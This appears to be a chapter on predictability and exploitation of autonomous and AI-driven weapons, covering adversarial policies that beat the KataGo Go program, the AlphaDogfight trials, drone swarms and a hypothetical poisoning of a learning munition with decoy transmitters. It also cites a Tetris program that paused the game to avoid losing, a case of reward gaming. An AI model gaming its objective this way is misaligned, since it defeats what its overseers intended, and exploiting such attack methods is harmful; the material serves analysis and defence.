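In the two-road problem, the enemy predicts a choice of road and gets there first. He can also use his prediction to steer the machine. Scharre calls this behavioral hacking, which he defines as taking advantage of a system's predictable behaviors to trick it into performing a certain way. He distinguishes it from spoofing, in which the enemy sends false data. A behavioral hacker can leave the software untouched and arrange the surroundings so that the machine, working as its designers intended, does what he wants.

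In 1943, German submarines began firing a new torpedo, mainly at the warships escorting Allied convoys, that steered itself toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Its rule was simple enough for the Allies to work out, and they soon had their escorts tow noisemakers. The best known, called Foxer, used metal pipes that clattered together in the water. A torpedo that followed its rule correctly turned toward the pipes, some distance behind the ship. But the noise also drowned out the sonar that the escort used to listen for submarines.

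German crews also had to predict the torpedo's behavior, because it could home in on their own submarine's propellers. They had orders to dive deep or go silent after firing so that it would not turn back toward them. Anyone on either side who knew the rule could protect himself. A designer who made the torpedo harder for the escorts to predict would also have had to ensure that the submarine's crew could still avoid it.

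The noisemaker was partly spoofing, since its sound was false data about the ship's location. The two categories often overlap, because false data is useful only to someone who knows how the machine will respond to it.

Scharre's example of behavioral hacking is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. The first official report attributed the crash to one automated sale, executed unusually fast, and its interaction with high-speed trading programs. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with market manipulation. Prosecutors accused him of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders' programs would treat them as a sign of falling demand. A senior official at the futures regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that helped set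 off the crash. Scharre is more cautious and treats behavioral hacking as a possible factor, since independent research points to a combination of causes.

A decoy that makes a weapon miss wastes one munition. Scharre worries more about an enemy turning the weapon against its owner's side, and he expects adversaries to have strong incentives to try. For example, if enemy engineers learned which signals trigger the radar-seeking munition's dive, they might imitate one from a boat drifting beside a friendly ship.

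### A detector that had only seen people walking

Learned systems may have this problem too. A learned policy is harder to read than a torpedo's rule, which fits in one sentence, but an enemy might be able to exploit it even without being able to read it.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre tells a story that counts against this idea. He heard it from an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers there spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having a group of Marines walk around in front of it. The next day they put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight did. Two somersaulted for some 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and shuffled forward, giggling, and another covered himself in fir branches and walked up disguised as a tree.

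The Marines had no access to the network and knew nothing about its parameters. They knew it had been trained on footage of people walking, because they were the people in the footage, and they guessed that it would fail on people who did something else. This is one anecdote about an early system, and an enemy would not usually have attended the training, but he can often guess roughly what the training data contained. If a force trains its detectors on exercises in its own country, with its own troops playing the enemy, a well-informed opponent can infer a good deal about what the data left out.

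### The superhuman Go program that lost to beginners' moves

Researchers have made much more careful measurements with Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The strongest publicly available program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the promising moves. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it plays.

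In one respect, predictability is less harmful in Go than in Luttwak's road example. Both players see the whole board, so a program that played perfectly could announce its moves in advance and lose nothing. But Go is too complex for perfect play, so every program has weaknesses. The useful prediction for an opponent is where the program will make a mistake.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to find such mistakes. They could not look inside KataGo's network, but they had a copy and could see its response to any position. Their program played repeatedly against this copy, whose policy never changed, and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. They started with weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as their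 program began to win.

The first attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The attacking program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

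The researchers then trained a new program against the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the new program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the new program still won 72 percent of 50 games.

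The program that beat KataGo plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, and what it has learned is specific to KataGo's errors. Before the experiment, anyone would have been very confident that KataGo could beat an opponent that a casual player can beat, and ordinary evidence about its strength would have supported that prediction. The attackers could predict the result better because they had studied how KataGo behaves in situations that its usual opponents never created. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

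A human could use the flaw too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the games and then beat a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time, without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### What the defenders tried

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023, the original attacking program won none of 50 games against the new version at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo, using about half as much computing as in the first round. The retrained program won 47 percent of games at a search setting of 4,096 positions a move.

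In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defenses, and newly trained opponents beat all three. The first was to train on many more such positions, as later versions of KataGo had done. The second was a nine-round arms race in which one program searched for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The third was to replace the program's neural network with a quite different type, a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

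| Version of KataGo attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, some practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

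The defenses cut the attacker's win rate from nearly 100 percent to about 50 percent and increased the training needed per win. But a 50 percent loss rate is still a bad result for a program that no human can beat in a normal game. A new attacker that had seen none of the earlier rounds won 81 percent of games against the final defender from the arms race when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The attacker had used less than 5 percent of the defender's computing. It needed much more training as KataGo searched more deeply.

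Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. People can barely see the differences and find every version about equally easy to stop, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its training method is the cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with its own habits, and may never be pushed into positions it misjudges. Armed forces that train a weapon only against simulated copies of their own tactics would run the same risk.

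How much of this carries over to war is debatable. Go gave the attackers advantages that no enemy has in battle, including fixed rules, a fully visible board and as many practice games as their computing budget allowed. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favor the defender. The program is superhuman, its training is adversarial from the start, and its opponent can only place a stone or pass. A weapon's enemies have many more ways to surprise it, and its average performance is usually much further from perfect.

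The attacks also depended on studying the right target. When Wang and colleagues ran their attacking program against two other superhuman Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of games against one and 3.5 percent against the other. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. The human expert did better because he understood the general idea of the trap, and he also beat one of those two programs.

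### How an enemy studies a fixed policy

The most direct way to study a weapon's policy is to capture a copy. If a munition lands without exploding and its computer survives, enemy engineers who get the software running have roughly the access that Wang and colleagues had. They can feed it recorded radar signals and see what makes it dive. The owner can make this harder by encrypting the software or having it erase itself, which leaves the enemy to learn by watching the weapon in use.

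An enemy can learn a great deal by watching, without stealing anything, if the policy stays the same. Suppose the crew whose munition can approach from eight directions uses them in the same order every night. Radar operators who record eight passes will know the whole cycle, and their chance of predicting the next direction will rise from 1/8 to nearly 1.

An enemy can also test hunches about when a machine fails. Suppose that operators have switched off their radars on 20 occasions when a munition was close, and it flew on without attacking every time. If the conditions were alike, they can be 95 percent confident that the munition attacks a silent radar less than about 14 percent of the time. That is enough evidence for an operator deciding whether to switch off a radar. The munition's owner needs far more evidence to trust it, because he has to establish that it doesn't fail in any common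 situation, while the enemy needs to find only one in which it does.

Software also makes it easier to search for that one situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for settings in which a game-playing program goes wrong, without first having to train an opponent. It works on programs of any design and collects many different failures rather than perfecting one. The owner can run such a search before deployment, with full access to the program. An enemy who obtains a copy can run it too, and needs to find only one failure that the owner missed.

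The Go results suggest that changing a policy destroys only part of an enemy's knowledge of it. Attacks tuned to one early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later ones, but attackers recovered much of their win rate each time with a fraction of the original computing. In the nine-round arms race, attacks trained on a new version also tended to work on all the versions before it. An army with new software on its latest munitions and old software on those in its depots might therefore find that the enemy's newest trick works best against the old stock.

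### When both sides consult the same adviser

An enemy who can buy the same product doesn't have to capture it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could develop an attack on an openly available system and then use it against a closed one. Military staffs that use commercial language models for planning face a milder version of this problem. An opponent can run the same models repeatedly, see which course of action they usually recommend, and prepare for it.

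Suppose that a staff has four crossing points on a river, and that the model it consults recommends the northern one in 80 runs out of 100. Commanders follow the model's advice 70 percent of the time, and when they reject it they are equally likely to choose any of the four. The chance that the attack comes in the north is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635

An enemy who knows the model's habits and how much the staff trusts it can put most of his guns in the north and be right nearly two times in three. Without the model, he could not have been right more than one time in four.

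So far, the evidence that AI advice makes people's choices more alike comes mostly from writing. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Switching to another supplier's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

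These experiments didn't involve military plans, and convergence could be higher or lower in war. Terrain, fuel and the range of guns narrow the options for everyone, so two good staffs may reach the same plan without a machine, as in Luttwak's example of the good road. But a staff also gives its model secret information about its own units, which the enemy cannot include in his question. A report that half the bridging equipment has broken down, for example, may change the model's answer completely.

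A staff can also check how exposed it is by asking a publicly available model the question the enemy would ask, giving it only the facts the enemy has. If the answer matches the staff's own plan, the staff has some reason to think the enemy expects that plan, and the commander can either change it or use the expected attack as the deception.

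## How adaptive optimization makes a system hard for both sides to foresee

A commander who finds that a public model recommends his plan can change the plan himself or leave the choice to an adaptive system that uses open-ended optimization. Open-ended optimization means searching for whatever action best achieves a goal, with few limits on the kinds of action considered, so the system considers a much wider range of actions than any staff would. An adaptive system changes its actions, or the policy that produces them, as the enemy and the surroundings change.

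One argument holds that armed forces will adopt such systems and lose the ability to foresee their own weapons. It has four premises:

1. An enemy who can forecast a system's behavior can beat it.
2. Wide search and adaptation defeat the enemy's forecast.
3. The same features defeat the commander's forecast.
4. Competition rewards the side that accepts this loss.

If all four points are true, rival forces will end up with weapons whose behavior neither side can foresee, even if every commander would prefer otherwise. Scharre has made several of these points separately, and he comes closest to connecting them in his writing on swarms.

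### Four ways to command a swarm

Scharre uses "swarm" to mean a group of robots that coordinate and adapt their movements to act as a whole. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) lists four models of command from most to least centralized. Suppose forty small drones are searching a coast for mobile radars.

- *Centralized control.* Every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its own task. The commander can read the tasks before the drones carry them out, so he can foresee almost every action while the radio links work. The enemy can't read them if the encryption holds. But he can foresee that the whole swarm will be in trouble if he jams the links or destroys the planner.
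- *Hierarchical control.* Squad-level controllers direct the drones and take orders from controllers above them. The commander knows which squad will search which bay, but not which drone will fly up which inlet. An enemy who finds one squad's controller can disrupt that squad and learn little about the others.
- *Coordination by consensus.* The drones exchange short messages and divide the work by voting or by auction. If the rule is that the nearest drone takes each new radar signal, the commander can forecast who will go only if he knows where the drones are. An enemy who has worked out the rule can switch on a radar at one end of the bay and expect the nearest drone to come.
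- *Emergent coordination.* There is no central plan, and the drones may not exchange messages at all. Each reacts to what its neighbors do, as birds in a flock do. The commander can foresee the general pattern, such as an even spread along the coast. The enemy has no messages to jam and no controller to attack.

Scharre's comparison covers speed, bandwidth and robustness as well as predictability. He writes that a fully decentralized swarm's "specific actions would not necessarily be predictable in advance", meaning that the people controlling it might not be able to predict them.

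The commander's ability to forecast individual actions falls steadily from the first model to the last, but the enemy's does not. Under centralized control, the enemy cannot forecast them because the plan is secret. Under emergent coordination there is no plan to steal, but each drone may follow rules simple enough to learn by watching. In Roght (2017), *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre gives the example of a rule that each drone stay neither too close to the others nor too far from them. An enemy who flew a few drones into the swarm might steer it along the coast. A force could therefore lose some of its ability to predict its own drones without becoming much harder for the enemy to predict.

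Scharre thinks the best swarm would change coordination models as conditions change, using a central planner when bandwidth is available and deciding locally when it is not. An enemy who jams the links can therefore push the swarm toward emergent coordination, leaving its commander less able to foresee what it will do next.

Emergent coordination can be hard to forecast even for someone who knows every rule. Scharre (2015) explains in *Unleash the Swarm* that ants find short routes to food by leaving a scent trail. Ants on the faster route get back sooner, so its scent grows stronger and attracts more ants. No single ant compares the routes. An observer can forecast that the colony will settle on the short route, but not which ants will take it.

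The forecast is much worse when the routes are equally good. Suppose that 99 drones cross a ridge through a left gap or a right gap, and that each tends to follow the ones before it. When N drones have crossed and L of them went left, the next goes left with probability

(1 + L) / (2 + N)

The first drone is therefore equally likely to go left or right. If it goes left, the second goes left with probability 2/3. Under this rule, every total on the left from 0 to 99 is equally likely, at 1 percent each. The chance of a fairly even split, with 40 to 59 drones on the left, is 20 percent. If the drones ignored one another and chose at random, that chance would be about 95 percent. Before the first drone crosses, the commander who wrote the rule can forecast the split no better than an enemy who has stolen it.

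Hälterlein (2025) draws on the theory of complex systems, whose many parts act on one another at once, in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*. He writes that nobody can simply predict such a system from its past behavior, and that a robot swarm modeled on animals takes on the risks of animal swarms along with their advantages.

### The paratroopers in Normandy

Scharre's historical example of decentralized action is the Allied airborne landing in Normandy on D-Day. The drop scattered the paratroopers, which wrecked the Allies' detailed plans but also made it nearly impossible for the Germans to counter the small groups now around, behind and inside their formations. Scharre sums up the guidance that still worked as running toward the gunfire and shooting anyone in a different uniform.

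The Allied commanders could no longer predict where their units would be, but could still predict what the men would try to do. The Germans could guess that paratroopers would attack, but not from where or in what strength. This is consistent with the argument that one disturbance can defeat both sides' forecasts, though the Allies kept the more useful part of theirs.

The case has limits as evidence. The scattering was an accident, and Scharre does not claim that the Allies would have done better to scatter the men on purpose. Some of the Germans' difficulty came from being attacked on all sides, which is hard to defend against even when expected. The guidance also worked because soldiers applied it with common sense, whereas a robot that followed it literally would shoot farmers because they wear different clothes too.

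Scharre would like small, expendable robots to cause similar disruption behind enemy lines. He points out in the interview with Roght that enemy soldiers who meet a robot scout can't tell whether it has working communications. They have to assume it has reported them, so they must destroy it and then move. The commander need not share this uncertainty, since he may know which scouts have radios.

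### The AI pilot that attacked head-on

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran in 2019 and 2020, are a good test of how wide search affects forecasts of a system's behavior. Eight teams built AI agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close-range combat, and the winner of the August 2020 final then fought a human pilot.

The strongest agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its policy to collect more. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University trained practice opponents for the teams. The newest version of an agent fought stored copies of earlier versions, meeting the more skilled ones more often. When it won often enough, the system stored a copy of it too and continued training.

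Heron Systems, a small American company, won the final with an agent called Falco. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Falco trained for about five weeks on at least 4 billion examples. It trained against a league of 102 agents that differed in their rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and network designs. Heron varied them so that Falco could beat any opponent, including one it had never met.

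The human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Falco won 5–0. The five fights lasted about ten minutes in all, and Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger never hit his opponent.

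Falco's main tactic was a head-on gun attack. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how, in the earlier rounds against other agents, Falco turned toward its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit gunshot angles to 135 degrees, which rules out most head-on shots. The simulation enforced neither limit, and DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that both aircraft routinely broke them. But Banger had spent years obeying them. He told reporters that he might be uncomfortable taking such a shot, and that the AI would exploit this.

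So the wide search found a tactic that pilots do not practice, and a forecast based on pilots' behavior would have missed it. This supports the premise that the enemy will find the system hard to foresee, but only for a first meeting. Falco repeatedly attacked in much the same way because its training had settled on a tactic that worked. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew what was coming. Searching a wide range of actions can produce a very regular policy, which surprises an opponent once and is then easy to describe.

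Banger could describe how Heron's agent, Falco, fought and still lost, which counts against the premise that an enemy who can forecast a system can beat it. He tried evasive maneuvers, and in the last fight he descended toward the minimum altitude, probably to exploit a known weakness. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had since corrected the fault through training, and Falco did not repeat it. Air Force Magazine reports that Banger survived longer in each round, while DeMay and colleagues say he survived the first passes only in the fifth.

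The pilot had a good forecast but no time or means to use it. Falco's policy stayed fixed during the event, so more fights might have shown him a way to beat it, as a long search revealed KataGo's weaknesses in Go. Falco also had advantages that no real aircraft would have. It had perfect information about both aircraft, and it scored damage by keeping a narrow cone pointed at the target, without having to fire bullets. The pilot did have the advantage of not feeling the forces of a hard turn. DARPA's commentator Justin Mock spoke of "superhuman aiming ability", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), but he limited the result to that scenario.

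The head-on attack could also have surprised Falco's own side. A pilot who blows up an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine, which is one reason for the 500-foot rule. An air force that had put Falco in real aircraft without studying it first might have lost some of them this way, but anyone who watched one simulated fight would have seen the problem. The owner of a fixed policy can discover such behavior in a simulator, while the enemy may not see it until combat.

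### What has flown since

Simulators do not remove every surprise. From December 2022 to September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that AI agents can fly it. In the final month, an agent fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with two safety pilots aboard the X-62A. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials withheld the score and acknowledged gaps between simulated and real tests. Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Air Force's test pilot school, said some of the agents' behavior differed from what the team had expected.

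Valpiani used trust to mean that the agent achieves the aim of the exercise while complying with pilots' written safety norms. He did not ask pilots to forecast each maneuver. The closest passes were at 2,000 feet and 1,200 miles an hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That distance is twenty times that of Falco's closest approaches. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

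In 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024). Since then, tests have moved toward ordinary aircraft and more realistic information. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that an agent steering by infrared sensor data intercepted a live jet 27 times over eight flights, whereas the earlier agent Falco received its opponent's exact position. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, with a pilot aboard to monitor it.

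The Air Force is also testing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that are meant to fight beside crewed ones. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of them general directives and software on board worked out the maneuvers, though the combat tasks were simulated (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). That month several of the jets also flew in formation and practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that both competing designs have now fired a live missile, the second of them in November at a digital target.

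Much like Yudkowsky's passenger on the way to the airport, the F-22 pilot can foresee the other aircraft's task but not each turn. Because he has to fly near it, he also needs to know which turns it will never make.

### When the weapon goes on learning

Falco did not learn during its fights with Banger, and most AI systems likewise stop learning before anyone uses them. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, considers systems that keep learning during use in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

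A weapon that keeps learning seems to be the strongest example for the argument, because each change of policy makes both the enemy's knowledge and the owner's tests outdated. Certification establishes that a system met certain requirements under stated conditions on a particular date. A later update may be small enough to leave nearly all of the test evidence valid, but the owner can't be sure of that without testing again.

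If the updates come between flights, the owner has a chance to do so. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that Shield AI, whose software flew the October formation, hopes and expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The policy would then stay fixed during each flight, with some hours for tests in between. If a simulated encounter took a minute, 100 computers could run 30,000 of them in five hours, about as many as it takes to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. This check would be useful, but only as good as the simulation.

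Certifying even a fixed learned policy is difficult. In 2024 Valpiani said that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. His team was able to change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over its 21 flights, and to switch between versions of an agent in the air, because safety pilots were aboard.

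An enemy can also manipulate a weapon that learns in the field. Areej warns that an adversary can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. Suppose the radar-seeking munition reports after each attack whether the target was a real radar, and its software attacks a type of signal only if at least half of the past targets with that signal were real. So far, 30 of 40 have been real. The enemy now sets out cheap transmitters that imitate the signal. After the munitions have attacked 21 of them, the share is 30 out of 61, just under half, and the munitions begin to ignore that type of signal, including those from real radars.

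The noisemakers that Allied escorts towed in 1943 fooled individual torpedoes without changing the rule that later ones followed, whereas the 21 transmitters change how every later munition behaves. The enemy knows the change is coming because he caused it, while the owner may find out only when the munitions stop attacking. Here adaptation makes the weapon more predictable to the enemy and less predictable to its commander. Adaptation defeats the enemy's forecast only if he cannot control what the weapon learns from.

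### What the commander knows and the enemy does not

A commander may know a system's goal, training and limits when the enemy does not. The claim that search and adaptation make the system unpredictable to its commander rests on the assumption that the commander knows no more than the enemy.

Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict how the system will pursue it. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Scharre mentions a Tetris program that learned to pause the game just before the last brick landed so that it would never lose. Its programmers knew the goal and could have forecast that the program would avoid losing, but they did not expect it to do so by pausing. DeMay and colleagues warn of the same risk in training AI pilots. A reward only for winning comes too rarely for an agent to learn quickly, so developers often add smaller rewards for moves that experts consider good, and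 these often encourage behavior that nobody intended.

Knowing about the training is more useful. Heron knew that its agents tended to fly into the ground when defending, and corrected the problem. Designers can also make a learned policy easier for its owner to follow. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent, which chose among several policies that had each learned one part of a fight. A controller who could see which policy was active would have some idea of what kind of maneuver to expect, an advantage the opponent would lack. But developers have this knowledge first, and it does not always reach operators. In 2003 the Army as a whole knew a good deal about the Patriot's weaknesses that the crews deciding whether to fire did not.

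Commanders know a system's limits more surely than anything else about it, because a limit can hold however the system arrives at its actions. In 2026 the Air Force's test pilot school tested safety rules on the X-62A that stop an agent from breaking limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

Scharre also gives a reason to doubt that swarms must surprise their owners. Animal swarms evolved, but people design robot swarms and direct them toward a task. Designers can test rules in simulation and keep only those whose results vary little. A commander can also steer the outcome. If the commander of the 99 drones orders the first ten through the left gap and lets the others follow the rule, the chance that most of the swarm goes left rises from one half to more than 99.9 percent. He can then predict the swarm's path almost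 with certainty, while an enemy who doesn't know about the order can't predict it until he sees the first drones arrive.

This objection refutes any claim that emergent behavior is unforeseeable in principle. Hälterlein himself reports complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman's view that there is order beneath apparent chaos, though its laws are probabilistic. But the behavior becomes hard to foresee again when the enemy takes part. Designers choose how their drones react to one another, but the resulting behavior also depends on the enemy's decoys, jamming and swarm, which they don't choose. A rule that gives steady results against every opponent in the simulator may give quite different ones against an opponent that wasn't simulated.

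A commander who uses wide search usually can't predict the system's next action. He can often still predict the range of actions and the likely result, as long as the system is running the policy his side tested and the enemy resembles the one in the tests.

### Whether competition rewards the loss

The last premise is about incentives. Suppose that two rivals each choose between a tight system, which their commanders can foresee well, and a loose one, which searches more widely. With equal systems, each side scores 50. A loose system gains g points against a tight one, at the rival's expense, but its own accidents always cost c points. One side's score is then:

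| | Rival uses tight | Rival uses loose |
|---|---|---|
| Own system tight | 50 | 50 − g |
| Own system loose | 50 + g − c | 50 − c |

If g is 10 and c is 5, the loose system is better by 5 points whatever the rival does. Both sides choose it, and both end with 45 instead of the 50 they could have had. Scharre tells The Cipher Brief that states might pursue autonomous weapons out of fear that others are doing so, and he calls such an arms race a failure of collective action. But if c is 15, the tight system is better whatever the rival does, and a side that accepts the loss does worse in the competition. The premise is true only where g is larger than c.

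Armed forces may misjudge which case they are in. The advantage of a loose system shows up in trials, where everyone can see a score of 5–0. But many of its accidents happen only in conditions the trials left out, as the Patriot's did, so a ministry that compares trial results will tend to underestimate c.

The US Air Force has so far acted as though c were large for aircraft that fly beside its own pilots. It withheld the dogfight scores but talked at length about safety norms, and it describes its new uncrewed jets as semi-autonomous. DARPA says hard questions remain about whether combat AI can be trusted in the confusion of war. There is also pressure the other way, since the Air Force wants 500 of the uncrewed jets ready for combat by 2032 and its secretary has called for speed at "the pace the threat demands".

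The balance is different for a cheap drone that flies alone over enemy territory. Scharre gives two practical reasons for letting such a weapon choose its own targets: machines decide faster than people, and an enemy may jam the link to the operator. Areej cites two reports from the war in Ukraine in 2026. In June a Ukrainian developer claimed that ten drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own while cut off from communications. In July a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded that it had flown without human guidance.

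Areej notes that neither case involved a weapon learning from the battlefield. The cases are evidence that armies under pressure will give up the chance to intervene, which makes a good forecast before launch more important. They also suggest why c may be small in an army's own accounts. A lone drone far from friendly troops is unlikely to hit its own side, and an army that counts only its own losses as accidents will leave out people like the three in Zaporizhzhia.

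## Methods that hide a plan from the enemy but not from one's own side

A commander can foresee what a system that behaves irregularly will do if its behavior follows a rule that the commander knows and the enemy does not. Frequency-hopping military radios have worked this way for decades. An enemy who finds the frequency of an ordinary radio can easily jam it by transmitting noise, so these radios change channel many times a second. Before a mission, crews load the same secret key into all their radios and set the clocks to the same time. Each radio uses the same formula to calculate the next channel from the key and the time, so sender and receiver switch together.

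The US Army's SINCGARS radios can use 2,320 channels and switch between them 111 times a second. An operator whose radio holds the key can predict the next channel with certainty, while an enemy without it has a 1 in 2,320 chance of guessing correctly. Jamming 100 channels at once would disrupt the signal only about 4 percent of the time. The enemy could also try to find and jam each new channel before the radio switches again, but would have about nine milliseconds.

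A receiver that listens across the whole band can still detect a hopping radio and roughly locate it. If a radio's clock drifts too far from the others, it loses contact with them, and its user can predict the next channel no better than the enemy can. Otherwise, friendly users can predict the next channel almost perfectly, because the sequence depends only on the key and the clock, and nothing the enemy does can change it. Ships and vehicles that move by a secret timetable don't have this advantage, because they also have to avoid one another.

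### The Queen Mary and HMS Curacoa

In both world wars, ships zigzagged to spoil submarines' aim. A torpedo can take minutes to reach a distant ship, so the submarine's captain has to aim at where the ship will be by then. If the ship turns at irregular intervals, his prediction is likely to be wrong. Friendly ships know when the turns are coming because they have the same timetable.

On 2 October 1942, the liner Queen Mary was nearing the end of an Atlantic crossing with about 10,000 American soldiers aboard. It was following zigzag pattern No. 8 at 28.5 knots, which moved it along its average course at 26.5 knots. HMS Curacoa, an elderly British cruiser protecting it against aircraft, could manage only 25 knots. The cruiser's captain, John Boutwood, kept to the liner's average course so that his guns could defend it. The liner was therefore slowly overtaking the cruiser while weaving from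 side to side.

At about half past one, an officer on the liner broke off a turn because it would have brought the ships too close together. The liner's captain, Cyril Illingworth, told him to carry on with the zigzag, saying that the cruiser's crew were used to escorting and would keep out of the way. About half an hour later, the pattern called for a turn to starboard. According to the case summary in Lloyd's Law Reports, *The "Queen Mary"* (1948), the cruiser was then about a mile away, slightly ahead of the liner's starboard side, and the new course brought the ships toward each other. The liner turned away only when they were about 400 yards apart, and it cut the cruiser in half.

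Because of the danger from submarines, the Queen Mary had orders not to stop, and other escorts came back hours later to rescue about 100 survivors. The naval casualty list gives 337 dead. Newspapers of the 1940s in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, gave similar figures, from 329 (*Curacoa Tragedy*) to 338 (*Cruiser Curacao to Blame*).

The cruiser's officers knew the zigzag plan. The summaries of the court rulings describe the zigzag as "known to Curacoa", and O'Neill writes in *Collision At Sea* that the two ships had arranged the irregular turns beforehand. Yet Boutwood testified that he and his officers doubted for a "longish period" whether the liner was holding a steady course. In another report in Papers Past, he called it inconceivable that an overtaking ship that knew the cruiser's speed would alter course appreciably, except by mistake or mischance. On the liner's bridge, the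 senior first officer thought the cruiser had a duty to keep clear. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *SS Queen Mary & the loss of HMS Curacoa 1942* (1998) reports that the liner's first officer was unconcerned when the cruiser was only about 500 meters away, because he expected it to turn.

The timetable let the cruiser's crew predict the liner's turns, but it did not specify which ship should give way when a turn brought them together. Each captain believed he had the right of way, so he expected the other ship to give way.

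The courts disagreed about the blame. In January 1947 Mr Justice Pilcher found the collision "solely due to the negligence of those on board the Curacoa", citing a bad lookout and a failure to turn away in time. O'Neill reports that the judge relied on a rule that escorts must keep out of the way of the ships they protect because escorts are faster and more maneuverable, but this escort was slower than the liner. The Court of Appeal then assigned two-thirds of the blame to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, and one-third to the liner's owners. The House of Lords upheld that division in February 1949. The families of the dead could claim damages from the owners only if the liner was at least partly to blame. *Appleby v. Cunard White Star, Ltd* (1949), in Lloyd's Law Reports, records claims by two of them.

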